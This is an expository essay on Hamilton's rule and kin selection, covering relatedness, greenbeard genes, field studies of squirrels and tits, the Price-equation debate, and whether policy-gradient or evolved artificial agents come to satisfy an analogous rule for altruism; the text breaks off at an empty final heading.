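# Hamilton's rule and altruism in trained AI agents

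## Hamilton's rule and the ways artificial agents are made

Hamilton's rule, from evolutionary biology, states that natural selection favours a trait that makes its bearer help another individual if rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. The rule goes back to Hamilton's *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), and biologists use it to explain altruism in animals, such as birds that feed another pair's chicks or worker bees that rear their mother's brood and leave few or no offspring. Researchers have since built artificial agents, such as robots, simulated creatures and game-playing programs, and some of these also give away resources they could have kept. It is not obvious that the same inequality governs them, because many do not reproduce.

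Altruism here means an act that lowers the actor's own success and raises another's, whatever the motive. An animal's success is measured in offspring, and an artificial agent's by whatever determines which agents are copied or which behaviours are reinforced. Dawkins (1979), in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*, gives the example of a lion with bad teeth. It chews slowly, so it eats less than it needs at a kill and leaves more for the pride. A gene for bad teeth is therefore technically a gene for altruism.

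### A sibling, a cousin and a stranger

A gene that makes its carriers leave fewer offspring should become rarer until it disappears. Almost none of the mathematical models of natural selection in the early 1960s allowed a trait to evolve if it was on average bad for those who had it. Parental care posed no problem only because biologists already measured fitness by counting surviving offspring. Hamilton looked at why parental care spreads. Each child has an even chance of carrying the parent's gene for caring, so care can add more copies of the gene through the children than it loses through the parent. Genetically, there is little special about the relationship between parent and child except that it is close, since a full sibling also has an even chance of carrying the gene and a first cousin has one chance in eight.

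The benefit must therefore exceed 1/r times the cost to the helper. This threshold is twice the cost for a full sibling, four times for a half-sibling, and eight times for a cousin.

In the donation game, two players each choose whether to cooperate. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b, with b greater than c. Let c = 1 and b = 3. If both cooperate, each ends up with 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. A lone cooperator loses 1 while the partner gains 3. Whatever the partner does, a player gets 1 more by defecting, yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the payoffs are extra offspring and genes determine who cooperates.

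| Recipient | r | rb | rb − c | Does selection favour giving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 1.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | −0.625 | No |
| Stranger | 0 | 0 | −1 | No |

In the sibling's case, a rare gene for giving costs its carrier one offspring and gains the sibling three. Half of carriers' siblings also carry the gene, so on average its bearers gain one and a half offspring for each one lost. Selection favors giving when relatedness exceeds the ratio c/b, the cooperation threshold, which is one third here. A half-sibling's relatedness is one quarter, just below the threshold. Raising b above 8 would be enough to favor giving to the cousin, but no value of b is enough for the stranger, whose relatedness is zero.

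Selection through relatives is also slow. Hamilton calculated that a gene that gives its carriers' siblings an advantage spreads at half the rate of one that gives the carriers themselves the same advantage. Biologists still argue about how general the rule is (van Veelen, 2025, *The general version of Hamilton's rule*), but the simple version is enough to state what it predicts here.

### Relatedness is similarity above the average

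Washburn's fallacy is the mistake of reading r as the share of genes that two individuals have in common. Members of one species share nearly all their genes, so on this reading r would be close to 1 for any pair, the stranger's row in the table would be badly wrong, and selection should favour kindness to everybody. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn raised this objection in 1978.

What r measures is how much more likely than a random member of the population the recipient is to carry the helper's trait. For a gene that an individual either has or lacks, one can write

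r = (q − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the frequency of the gene in the population and q is the chance that the recipient of a carrier's help is also a carrier. Suppose 99% of a population already has the gene for giving. A carrier's full sibling then has it with probability 0.995, a cousin with probability 0.99125 and a stranger with probability 0.99. In raw terms these are almost the same. But the formula gives 1/2, 1/8 and 0, exactly as it would if the gene were rare.

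The average is the right baseline because selection changes the proportions of genes in a population. Hamilton split the effect of any act into two parts. A share r of the benefit goes to copies of the helper's own genes. The remaining share, 1 − r, goes to genes in the proportions the population already has, so it makes the population bigger without changing its make-up. Hamilton called this second part the diluting effect. When the recipient is a stranger, r is zero and the whole benefit falls into this part. The diluting effect changes how fast selection happens but not which gene spreads.

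Dawkins, who included the fallacy among the twelve misunderstandings, answered it by considering a population in which everyone helps everyone, joined by a few individuals that help only their kin. A kin-helper's help is likely to go to another kin-helper, while a universal helper's help goes to both types in proportion to their numbers. The kin-helpers therefore increase, even though nearly everyone who receives universal help at the outset is a universal helper.

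Relatedness can also be negative, which matters in the small populations common in simulations. In a group of ten agents with five helpers, a helper that meets one of the other nine at random has a 4/9 chance of meeting another helper, slightly less than one half because it cannot meet itself. The formula then gives r = −1/9, so indiscriminate giving does slightly worse here than it would in an infinite population of strangers.

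### How help reaches other bearers of the trait

Hamilton's rule requires assortment, meaning that helpers help other helpers more often than they would by chance. Animals don't need to know their relatives or calculate relatedness for this to happen. One source of assortment is kin recognition, the ability to tell relatives from others and direct help to them. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, imagined an animal that helps all its neighbours alike and just breaks even. If it learned to help only the close relatives among them, it would come out ahead at once. We would expect kin recognition where mistakes are likely, and some of the evidence fits. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week, about when chicks can move well enough to wander into the wrong nest. Noddies,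 terns that nest in trees, do not recognise their own young at any age.

Where animals stay near their birthplace, neighbours tend to be relatives, so altruists can help kin without recognising them. Hamilton called such populations viscous and expected altruism to be most common in them. Dawkins pointed out that a crude habit, such as sharing food with whatever is in the nest, is then enough. But the relatives who receive help also compete with one another, and with the helper's own offspring, for the same space and food. *Kin selection of time travel*, a paper on dormancy, recounts the mathematician Peter Taylor's result that in the simplest model of limited dispersal the two effects cancel exactly, so keeping relatives together does nothing for altruism. The cancellation is fragile, and *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists models that break it,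 for example by letting groups grow or spread into empty sites, by having relatives move away together, or by having altruists disperse less than cheats. Clustering alone, in nature or in a simulation, is therefore weak grounds for expecting altruism, because the outcome also depends on where the competition happens.

The third possibility needs no family ties. Hamilton described a cluster of genes that would produce a visible feature, the ability to perceive that feature in others, and a social response to it. Dawkins illustrated the idea with a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and a tendency to be altruistic towards green-bearded individuals, which is why it is called the greenbeard effect. Two strangers with the gene may be no more alike than average across the rest of their genomes. *Selfish genetic elements* explains that the relatedness that counts is at the gene that causes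 the helping. This is probably the most useful of the three ideas for artificial agents, since two programs can have the same disposition to give with little or no common ancestry.

Greenbeards were long a thought experiment, but biologists have identified candidates in yeast, fire ants and slime moulds. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells that gather into one body when food runs out. About 80% of the cells become spores, and the rest die building the stalk that holds the spores up. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, studied two linked genes, one for a signal on the cell surface and one for the receptor that detects it. They mixed ordinary cells with mutants whose receptor was permanently switched on. The mutants gathered in the regions that form the stalk, and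 the ordinary cells made about 24% more spores than they did on their own. The mutants' own spore count did not fall significantly, so the experiment is better evidence of the benefit to the ordinary cells than of the cost to the mutants.

The same experiments produced cheats. Cells that lacked the receptor but kept the signal made very few spores alone. When mixed with ordinary cells, they made more than seven times as many, while the ordinary cells' output dropped by 24%. The cheats could exploit only partners with a matching signal. Greenbeards remain vulnerable to such cheats, which display the beard and receive help without giving any.

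### Tests in wild animals

Measuring r in the field is fairly easy with genetic markers. Measuring b and c is hard, because it means knowing how many offspring an animal would have had if it had behaved differently. Bourke (2014), in *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*, found twelve studies that had estimated all three in natural populations. In ten of them, helping reduced the number of offspring the helper had. Among those ten, rb exceeded c in five, exceeded it in some years or group sizes in three, and roughly equalled it in one. In the last, on the workers of a halictid bee, rb was less than c, and the original researchers suspected that queens were manipulating the workers into helping. These results are fairly good support for the rule, but they varied with conditions. In two of the five wasp species studied, rb exceeded c for females joining another female's nest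 only when the group was very small, and for one of those species it did not exceed c at any group size in a year of drought.

*Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) is often cited as a clean test of Hamilton's rule. The squirrels live alone, so a mother who adopts an orphan does not gain from having a larger group around her. The study found five adoptions in 2,230 litters over 19 years in Yukon. All five were by kin, although unrelated nursing females were also nearby each time. If kinship made no difference, this pattern would have a probability of about 1%. In 29 other litters, the mother died with a possible foster mother nearby and no adoption followed. Only two of those litters had a nursing relative within reach, and in both cases adoption would not have satisfied the rule (rb − c = −0.0217).

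The five adoptions are weaker evidence than they first appear, and the refusals to adopt non-kin are more persuasive. Two of the foster mothers had just lost their own litters, so the formula put their cost at zero. For two more, rb exceeded c by 0.0002. In only one case did rb clearly exceed c for a mother who still had young of her own. The pedigrees traced only the mothers' side, however, so true relatedness, and therefore the margins, may have been higher.

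Long-tailed tits offer a larger sample. When a pair's nest fails late in the season, some of these birds help feed the chicks of another pair, usually relatives, whom they recognise by calls learned in the nest. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, put the average relatedness of helper to brood at only 0.16. A helper increased the number of male chicks that survived to join the breeding population by about 0.29. Weighted by relatedness, and including a small gain from the helped father's better survival, the benefit was 0.0479, compared with a cost of 0.0287.

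The cost, however, is an inference. Helpers survived better than birds that could have helped but didn't, 56% against 24%. Hatchwell and colleagues argue that the birds that didn't help were already in poor condition. Using a group of birds with no relatives to help, they estimate that 79% of healthy birds would have survived if they had not helped. The rule would still hold if the cost were considerably higher than this estimate implies. The benefit is less certain. At the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, a helper adds 0.11 young males, and the weighted benefit falls below the cost.

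*Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* makes the more basic objection that studies of this design do not test the rule at all, because they typically start from an existing behaviour and then fit b and c to it by regression. Artificial evolution at least avoids the need to start from an existing behaviour, because the experimenter can fix the conditions in advance and see whether altruism appears, as was done with robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*.

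### What b and c count

The field biologists went to such trouble because b and c are changes in the number of offspring, not amounts of food or effort. If a helper gave up one unit of fitness and the recipient gained exactly one, the rule would be satisfied only if r were greater than 1. Even clones, with r equal to 1, would only break even, so Hamilton concluded that one-for-one transfers of fitness never evolve.

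A one-for-one transfer of food can satisfy Hamilton's rule when the recipient needs the food more than the donor does. Suppose a well-fed animal gives a meal to a starving one. The donor's chance of surviving the winter falls from 0.98 to 0.97, and the recipient's rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The donor loses 0.01 and the recipient gains 0.10, so the threshold c/b is 0.1, and relatedness between first cousins (0.125) exceeds it. Hamilton explained mutual grooming in much the same way. Grooming takes little effort, and an animal cannot clean the parasites off its own back, so even distant relatedness within the troop may be enough.

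For artificial agents, b and c are the quantities that feed into copying or reinforcement. An experimenter can easily mistake the tokens or pellets that change hands for these quantities. If a designer rewards an agent for every gift, giving may not reduce the agent's net reward, in which case it is not altruism in the sense used here, even if it looks generous.

### Breeding a network and training one

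Most of the agents discussed here are neural networks, programs that use a long list of adjustable numbers called weights to turn inputs, such as sensor readings, into actions. The weights determine the agent's behaviour, and the two main ways of finding good weights differ on the point that Hamilton's rule depends on.

Neuroevolution imitates breeding. The experimenter starts with a population of networks with random weights and lets each one act in a simulated world. The next generation gets its weights from the networks that do well, either on a score the experimenter defines or by surviving and reproducing in the simulation. The copies have small random changes and sometimes mix two parents' weights. The cycle repeats, often for hundreds of generations. In the basic version, a network learns nothing during its life, and the population improves only because some weights leave more copies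 than others, so this method has heredity in the full sense. Cost and benefit are changes in the number of copies, and the experimenter can control relatedness by deciding which networks share a group. If each network plays the donation game with an exact copy of itself, and both give with probability p, each scores (b − c)p on average. Networks with a higher p therefore leave more descendants, and giving spreads.

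Reinforcement learning adjusts one network through its own experience. In the policy gradient method, the network assigns a probability to each available action, picks one accordingly and receives a number called the reward. The training program then shifts the weights by an amount proportional to

R × ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, the gradient ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that makes this action more likely, and R is the reward that followed. A large reward gives a large push towards repeating the action. In practice programmers usually subtract an average reward from R first, so that a worse-than-average result makes the action less likely. Millions of such nudges add up to a behaviour.

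The networks here have no offspring and do not compete to leave copies, so there is no population in which a gene for giving could become more common. Training instead changes how often a single agent takes each action. In the donation game, if the agent gives with probability p and its partner independently gives with probability q, the agent's average reward is bq − cp. Raising p lowers this reward at the rate c, regardless of b. In the setup so far, training on the agent's own reward therefore pushes giving towards zero, however much the partner would gain and however closely the partner resembles the agent.

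Programmers often control several agents with one set of weights, a practice called parameter sharing, partly because every agent's experience then helps to train all of them. These agents are alike because they run the same network, not because altruism produced more copies of it, so they differ from clones, for which r would be 1. Whether their likeness has any of the effects of relatedness depends on which rewards the training program assigns to which actions. Hybrid schemes, which train several networks by gradient methods and periodically overwrite the worst with copies of the best, have heredity to the extent that they copy.

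Language models also get their weights from gradient training. Unlike a slime mould or a simple game-playing network, though, a trained language model can read a description of its partner and reason about what to do, without any selection or weight update. If it gives more to a partner described as similar, the pattern may look like Hamilton's rule but have a different cause.

Do artificial agents begin giving away things they could have kept when r, or whatever takes its place, rises above c/b, and stop when it falls below, even though nobody wrote that result into the reward or the choice of partners? Can training without heredity produce lasting altruism that the rule would forbid?

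## When the rule is a prediction and when it is only bookkeeping

We can test whether agents begin to give when r rises above c/b only if r, b and c have values before the agents evolve. Much of the theoretical literature calculates b and c afterwards, from how many offspring each individual left. The inequality then cannot fail, so finding that it holds is not a discovery. The algebra behind the two versions of the rule is short and differs at only one step.

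### From counting copies to rb > c

The algebra starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970. Give each individual a score p, which is 1 if it has the trait for helping and 0 if it does not, and let w be its number of offspring. The average score changes between one generation and the next by an amount Δp̄ that satisfies

w̄Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

where a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance is positive when individuals with the trait leave more offspring than those without it. The last term covers differences between parents and their own offspring, and it is zero if offspring are exact copies. In neuroevolution it is not quite zero. Where hardly any agent helps, mutation creates more helpers than it destroys, so a little helping can persist even though selection opposes it. The derivation leaves this term out.

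Now assume that help works in the simplest possible way. Everyone starts from the same baseline α, loses c by helping and gains b if the partner helps:

w = α − cp + bq + ε

Here q is the partner's score and ε is luck, which has nothing to do with either score. Put this expression for w into the covariance. The baseline drops out because a constant does not covary with anything, and luck drops out because it is unrelated to p. What remains is

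w̄Δp̄ = −c Var(p) + b Cov(p, q) = (rb − c) Var(p), with r = Cov(p, q) / Var(p)

As long as the population contains both types, Var(p) is positive, so helping becomes more common exactly when rb > c. Relatedness is now the slope of the regression line that predicts a partner's score from an individual's own. For a trait that is either present or absent, this slope is the chance that a helper's partner helps minus the chance that a non-helper's partner does, and it gives the same values as the earlier formula for r.

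For example, sixteen agents might form eight pairs, with b = 3, c = 1 and a baseline of 2 offspring each. In three pairs both agents help, in three neither does, and two pairs are mixed. Six of the eight helpers have a helping partner, compared with two of the eight non-helpers, so r = 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2. The six helpers with helping partners leave 4 offspring each and the other two leave 1, for an average of 3.25. The two non-helpers who receive help leave 5 each and the six who don't leave 2, for an average of 2.75. The gap of 0.5 equals rb − c. Helpers produce 26 of the 48 offspring, so their share rises from 50% to about 54%.

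None of this involves families or even genes, but it does require individuals to leave copies in proportion to w. Policy-gradient training copies nothing, so it needs its own derivation.

### Fixed costs and fitted costs

In the additive version of the rule, b and c are fixed properties of helping. They don't depend on who meets whom or how many helpers there are. Someone who knows b, c and r can therefore predict what selection will do, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

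The general version drops the assumption about how help works. It fits the equation for w by least squares to the numbers of offspring that a population actually produced, and defines b and −c as the fitted slopes. Least squares always leaves errors that are uncorrelated with p and q, so the term ε drops out for every population, and the fitted rb exceeds the fitted c exactly when the trait became more common. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* sets out this form of the derivation, which goes back to the biologist David Queller.

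For the sixteen agents above, the fit returns b = 3 and c = 1, and the two versions agree. But the general version also covers cases in which no one helps anyone. Van Veelen imagines two variants of a stretch of DNA that does nothing, each carried by half of a small population. One variant will probably be slightly more common in the next generation by chance, and Price's covariance for that variant is then positive. Fitted values of b and c would satisfy rb > c, although the variant has neither a cost nor a benefit. Such chance changes are very common in simulated populations of a few dozen agents.

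### Synergy

Luck averages out over many runs. Synergy, where joint help yields more than the sum of its parts, does not. Suppose that two agents who help each other each receive a bonus d = 0.5 on top of the usual b = 3 and c = 1:

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 2.5 | −1 |
| Agent does not help | 3 | 0 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, since not helping pays better against either kind of partner. Let relatedness be 1/4. The cooperation threshold from the bare b and c is 1/3, so the additive rule forbids helping at any frequency. The actual effect of selection depends on how often a helper collects the bonus, which depends on how many helpers there are. Fitting b and c to the offspring numbers at three frequencies gives:

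| Share of helpers | Fitted c | Fitted b | rb − c | Share in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | 3.13 | −0.09 | Falls |
| 50% | 0.75 | 3.25 | +0.06 | Rises |
| 90% | 0.63 | 3.37 | +0.21 | Rises |

The game is the same in every row. The fitted cost falls as helpers become common only because the equation has no term for the bonus, so least squares spreads the bonus over the two slopes. The fitted values in each row give the correct direction of selection for that row, but the values fitted at 10% helpers would give the wrong direction at 50%.

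The remedy that van Veelen favours is to keep b and c as they are and give the bonus a term of its own. Helping then spreads when

rb + [r + (1 − r)p̄]d > c

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a helper's partner also helps. With the numbers above, the inequality holds when helpers make up more than a third of the population. This is a real prediction, though a slightly awkward one for anyone running simulations, because with the same r, b, c and d, a population keeps its helpers if it starts with many and loses them if it starts with few.

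Another natural definition of the cost is what a helper would have gained by not helping while everyone else acted as before. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* calls this the counterfactual method and shows that the rule can then fail, as it does in this game. When 30% of the population helps, a helper's partner helps with probability 0.475. Not helping would have raised the helper's payoff by 0.76 on average, and helping raises the partner's by 3.24, so rb − c is about +0.05. But the true effect of selection is −0.01, and helping declines. The counterfactual method includes all of the helper's own bonus and a quarter of its partner's, which counts some of the bonus twice because helpers already receive it whenever they meet one another.

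A network that can give away any amount of food is easier to analyze in some ways than one that must either help or not. In *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, Frank (2013) recalls abandoning Hamilton's rule because nothing like it had appeared in studies of many different traits. Work with Peter Taylor then showed that the rule had been there in marginal form. In this form, evolution stops where slightly more help would cost the giver exactly r times what it would bring the recipient. Suppose that giving away a fraction x of its food reduces an agent's offspring by x² and increases its partner's by 2x. The marginal cost is 2x and the marginal benefit is 2, so giving stops increasing at x = r. Full siblings should give half their food and cousins an eighth. Both b and c vary with the amount given, but the set-up determines them, not the result.

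### The dispute since 2010

Biologists have argued about these two versions for years, often without saying which one they meant. *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford, 2019) traces the current debate to a 2010 article in *Nature* by the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson. They questioned the value of inclusive fitness, the wider theory around Hamilton's rule, which Wilson had once been among the main biologists to support. The theory scores an action by its effect on the actor's own offspring plus its effect on others' offspring, weighted by relatedness. They claimed that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", which is at least arguable for the additive version, since the effects of help in nature are seldom additive.

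*Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011) replied that the theory does not need to assume additive effects, pairwise interactions or weak selection, and is as general as natural selection itself. The reply had 137 signatories, by Birch and Okasha's (2015) count. Its claim is also correct, provided it refers to the general version.

Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) then criticised the general version directly, calling the regression method "useless for the prediction or interpretation of evolutionary processes", in particular because it cannot distinguish correlation from causation. For example, a trait might make agents follow whichever neighbour has the most food, without affecting that neighbour. Well-fed agents leave more offspring and also tend to have followers as partners. Having a follower is therefore correlated with having more offspring, so the regression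 gives a positive benefit even though followers provide none.

In their 2011 defence, Gardner, West and Wild proposed thinking of nature itself as the statistician, with gene frequencies responding to the average effects that a regression measures. Van Veelen replies that least squares is useful in statistics because it recovers an unknown relationship from noisy data. A theorist who has written down the payoffs already knows the relationship, and gains nothing by replacing it with a simpler one that does not fit. This seems right as a point about prediction, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that the rule organises research. An experimenter can still work out which quantities to vary by dividing selection into an actor's effect on itself and r times its effect on others.

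The signatories also had evidence of successful prediction. Their main example was sex allocation, or how parents divide their investment between sons and daughters. If brothers will compete with one another for mates, some of a mother's investment in sons is wasted, so the theory predicts that she should invest more in daughters. Abbot and colleagues report that such predictions have explained up to 96% of the variance in sex ratios across species and up to 66% within species, while the average for studies in ecology and evolution is 5.4%. The gap is large, even though comparing one field's best results with a broad average favors the theory. The predictions came from models that specify beforehand how mating, dispersal and brood size affect the number of grandchildren. Their success supports using inclusive fitness to build models, but it isn't evidence that the fitted inequality predicts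 anything by itself.

The dispute has partly narrowed. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, re-examined the 2010 model of how insects evolve sterile workers and argued that relatedness matters in it after all. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, objected that the new models were about hypothetical phenomena. But according to Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, their critics now said only that when relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which species evolve workers. Queller and colleagues replied that Hamilton's rule already implies this, because with r fixed, only b and c can vary.

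Van Veelen has since argued that generality is no reason to prefer rb > c, because many other rules are just as general. Fitting an equation that leaves out the partner gives the rule that a trait spreads if its carriers leave more offspring, which also gets the direction of selection right in every population. So do rules with a synergy term or any number of further terms. Van Veelen's test is whether a rule's coefficients stay constant as the population changes. In the synergy example, b and c stay constant only once the bonus has its own term. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the general rule holds in some species, and field studies should instead examine what form the payoffs take.

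The reviewers' comments, which *eLife* published with the paper, are fairly representative of the current debate. One reviewer welcomed the result but doubted that field biologists could estimate the additional terms when they rarely manage to estimate b and c. The reviewer also pointed out that most tests of kin selection compare cases with higher and lower relatedness. Van Veelen agreed that more relatedness brings more cooperation under a wide range of conditions. Another reviewer dismissed the paper for treating an exact result as an approximation. Van Veelen replied that the paper repeatedly says the standard rule is exact, and it does. The remaining disagreement is about whether an exact statement with shifting coefficients explains anything.

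*Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025), a commentary on the same paper, supports van Veelen but notes that, like the old rule, the new rules do not predict the outcome of selection. This is correct when a biologist fits the coefficients to a generation that has already reproduced. It matters less for artificial agents, because an experimenter who wrote the payoff table knows b, c and d from the start and can calculate the one-third threshold above before running the experiment.

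The most recent defence is Wild and West's *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (2026). They say explicitly that their regression models an assumed causal relationship and that they do not infer causes from it, which concedes much of the 2013 criticism. When working out which type will be more common in the long run, they credit half the synergy bonus to the actor and half to the recipient. With d = 0.5, this makes the cost 0.75 and the benefit 3.25, as in the 50% row of the table.

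They mainly criticize a proposal to count all of an individual's own offspring, including those it has because others helped, and then add its effects on relatives. This counts the same help twice, once for the giver and once for the receiver. Between full siblings with b = 1.5 and c = 1, an altruist gains ½b from its siblings' help, loses c, and gets another ½b for the help it gives. The total is b − c = +0.5, so helping appears to spread. Counting each benefit once gives ½b − c = −0.25, so helping declines. Anyone adding up the scores of simulated relatives could make the same mistake.

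### Relatives who help and then compete

A prediction can also be wrong when b and c are perfectly additive, if they leave out what happens to the extra offspring. This happens in Taylor's 1992 model of a viscous population. A numerical example shows why help from relatives and competition with them cancel out in that model.

One example is a population divided into many patches, each with four adults. The organisms are haploid, meaning they carry one copy of each gene, as an artificial agent carries one set of weights. Every adult produces many young and dies. Each of the young moves to a random patch with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays. The young in each patch then compete for its four places. Helping slightly lowers an adult's fertility and raises that of its patchmates, with the loss and gain in the ratio c = 1 to b = 3.

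Relatedness builds up because neighbours often share a parent. Two adults in the same patch can have a recent ancestor in common only if both were born there, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In that case they have the same parent with probability 1/4, and otherwise their parents were two different patchmates, related by r. Hence

r = 0.81 × (1/4 + 3/4 × r)

which gives r ≈ 0.52. The simple rule then puts the net effect of helping at 0.52 × 3 − 1, or about +0.55, so altruism should do very well.

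But the patch still has only four places. Each act of help adds b − c = 2 extra young to the patch, and those young take places from others. An extra youngster stays at home with probability 0.9, and nine tenths of the competitors it meets there are also locals. So for each extra youngster, 0.81 of a local loses its place. That local is the helper's own child with probability 1/4 and a patchmate's child otherwise, which makes its relatedness to the helper 1/4 + 3/4 × r. Multiplying the two gives exactly the expression for r above. The loss to the helper's relatives is therefore r(b − c), about 1.03, and the full condition for helping to spread is

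rb − c − r(b − c) > 0, which reduces to −c(1 − r) > 0

The net effect no longer depends on the benefit b, so with these numbers it stays at −0.48 however large b is. Reducing movement raises r but increases competition among relatives by the same amount. Helping can spread only if it increases the helper's own fertility, in which case it is not altruism.

*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* concludes that, in general, positive relatedness is not enough for cooperation, which must also be more local than competition. In simulations of their synergy model, Wild and West found that less mixing made cooperation harder, because the harm from local competition outweighed the gain in relatedness.

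Room to expand is the most straightforward way to break the cancellation. If the extra young can fill empty sites, they displace nobody, which restores the full +0.55. Partial relief may be enough, since helping in the example breaks even when about 47% of the competition disappears. Group dispersal can also break the cancellation. Relatives that leave and settle together can still help one another, but their young no longer crowd only the group's original patch. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* also lists sex differences in dispersal, and dormancy, which spreads competition over time just as movement spreads it over space.

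Overlapping generations also break the cancellation, but only slightly. Suppose that half of the adults survive each season and breed again. An adult may now share a patch with its own grown offspring, which raises r to about 0.63. The fraction of extra young that displaces locals is still 0.81, and local competition subtracts about 0.58 for each unit of b − c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the net effect is still −0.29. For altruism to be favoured, the benefit would have to be almost ten times the cost.

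In simulated worlds, these conditions are often side effects of programming choices, such as whether a newborn agent needs an empty cell and whether its parent dies to make room. They need to be checked in each simulation, including the food-sharing simulation discussed later, where viscosity mattered most.

### Small populations and the value of harm

In a small population where everyone competes with everyone else, even unrelated individuals are measurably rivals. Because r is measured relative to the population average, an individual's relatedness to everyone, including itself, must average zero. Its relatedness to itself is 1, so its relatedness to the other N − 1 individuals must sum to −1, an average of −1/(N − 1). In a population of ten, this is −1/9, the value found earlier for helpers meeting at random.

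Hamilton's rule works as usual with a negative r. Helping a random member of such a population can spread only if it also pays the helper. Harming one can spread even when it is costly, because a negative benefit multiplied by a negative relatedness is positive. If an act costs the actor c and takes h from a random victim, the condition becomes

h / (N − 1) > c

Biologists call it spite when an agent harms another at a cost to itself. With two agents competing for a single place, r is −1, and any harm greater than its cost to the agent inflicting it is worth doing, since whatever one loses the other gains. With ten agents the harm must be more than nine times the cost, and with a thousand it must be more than 999 times, so the effect hardly matters. Evolving controllers in a population of ten by copying the highest scorers therefore creates a small incentive for sabotage, and the agents may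 well block one another.

The same thing can happen in a large population if the experimenter is too tidy about composing groups. *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012) gives relatedness within groups of n as

R = (nF − 1) / (n − 1)

where F measures how much the groups differ in composition, from 0 if they are all alike to 1 if each contains a single type. Groups of clones have F = 1 and R = 1. Groups drawn at random from a large population have F = 1/n, because chance alone makes them differ, and R is zero. But suppose an experimenter balances the teams so that every group of four contains exactly two helpers. Now F is zero and R is −1/3. A helper has one helper among its three teammates, and a non-helper has two. As long as the experimenter keeps balancing the teams, non-helpers receive more help than helpers do, and an agent that harms its teammates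 gains whenever the total harm is more than three times its own cost, even if the population runs to thousands.

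## What stands in for relatedness under gradient training

In Price's equation, a trait becomes more common when it covaries positively with number of offspring. The policy-gradient update has a very similar form, with reward in place of offspring and a single action in place of a trait. Applying this update to the donation game shows what can replace relatedness (r) when nothing reproduces. The result is derived from the update rule rather than from experiments, but published findings agree with several of its cases.

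### From rewards to βb − c

Let a be 1 if an agent gives in a particular game and 0 if it does not, and let a′ be the same for its partner. The agent's reward is then

R = ba′ − ca

Suppose that the agent gives with probability p, and that its only weight, θ, is the log-odds of giving, log(p / (1 − p)). The term ∇ log π(a) in the update then equals a − p, which is positive after giving and negative after not giving. Over many games, the average push on θ is

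E[R(a − p)] = Cov(R, a) = (βb − c) Var(a), with β = Cov(a′, a) / Var(a)

Like r, β is a regression slope. It equals the chance that the partner gives when the agent gives, minus the chance that the partner gives when the agent does not. Var(a) is p(1 − p), which is positive unless the agent always or never gives, so training makes giving more frequent exactly when βb > c.

This resembles Hamilton's rule, except that β compares different games played by one agent, while r compares individuals. β measures whether the agent's partner was more generous in the games where the agent happened to give, so two agents with identical weights can have a β of zero.

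### Identical copies that learn to defect

In the simplest set-up, each agent has its own network and learns from its own reward. Each network draws a fresh random number to choose its action, so the two actions are independent, which makes β zero and the direction of learning −c. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) proved in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* that random pairing leads a population of such learners, on average, to pure defection. Keeping the same partner for a whole episode didn't help, because the agents couldn't remember what the partner had done.

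When one network controls both players, raising θ makes both more generous. Each player's expected reward is (b − c)p, which has slope b − c in p. The usual training program does not follow this slope, because it treats the partner as part of the environment. It multiplies each player's reward by the term for that player's own action and adds the results. Each player contributes −c times p(1 − p), so the shared network learns to defect. With b = 3 and c = 1, both players end up with 0, although each would get 2 if the network cooperated.

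The program leaves out the effect of one player's action on the other player's reward. If it credited each reward to both players' actions, the missing term would add b and the direction would become b − c. The two programs have the same weights, game and payoffs, and may differ by a single line of code. Neuroevolution with identical copies follows b − c from the start because it scores whole networks.

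*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) reports a matching result for value-based learners, which estimate the reward that follows each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner keeps trying every action, its estimates become accurate, and it settles on a policy, then every action it still takes must be the best one available given that policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, it can therefore settle only on a Nash equilibrium, where neither player would gain by deviating alone. The only Nash equilibrium of the donation game is mutual defection.

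The main example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor who knows the agent's policy decides whether to fill a box. The agent can always take an extra 5, and the box holds 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of leaving the 5 alone. Apart from a constant, this is the donation game against a copy with b = 10 and c = 5. The best policy is never to take the extra 5. A learner that keeps exploring cannot settle on this policy, and one that stops exploring can do so only because it no longer observes the payoff from taking the 5.

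### When copies share their luck

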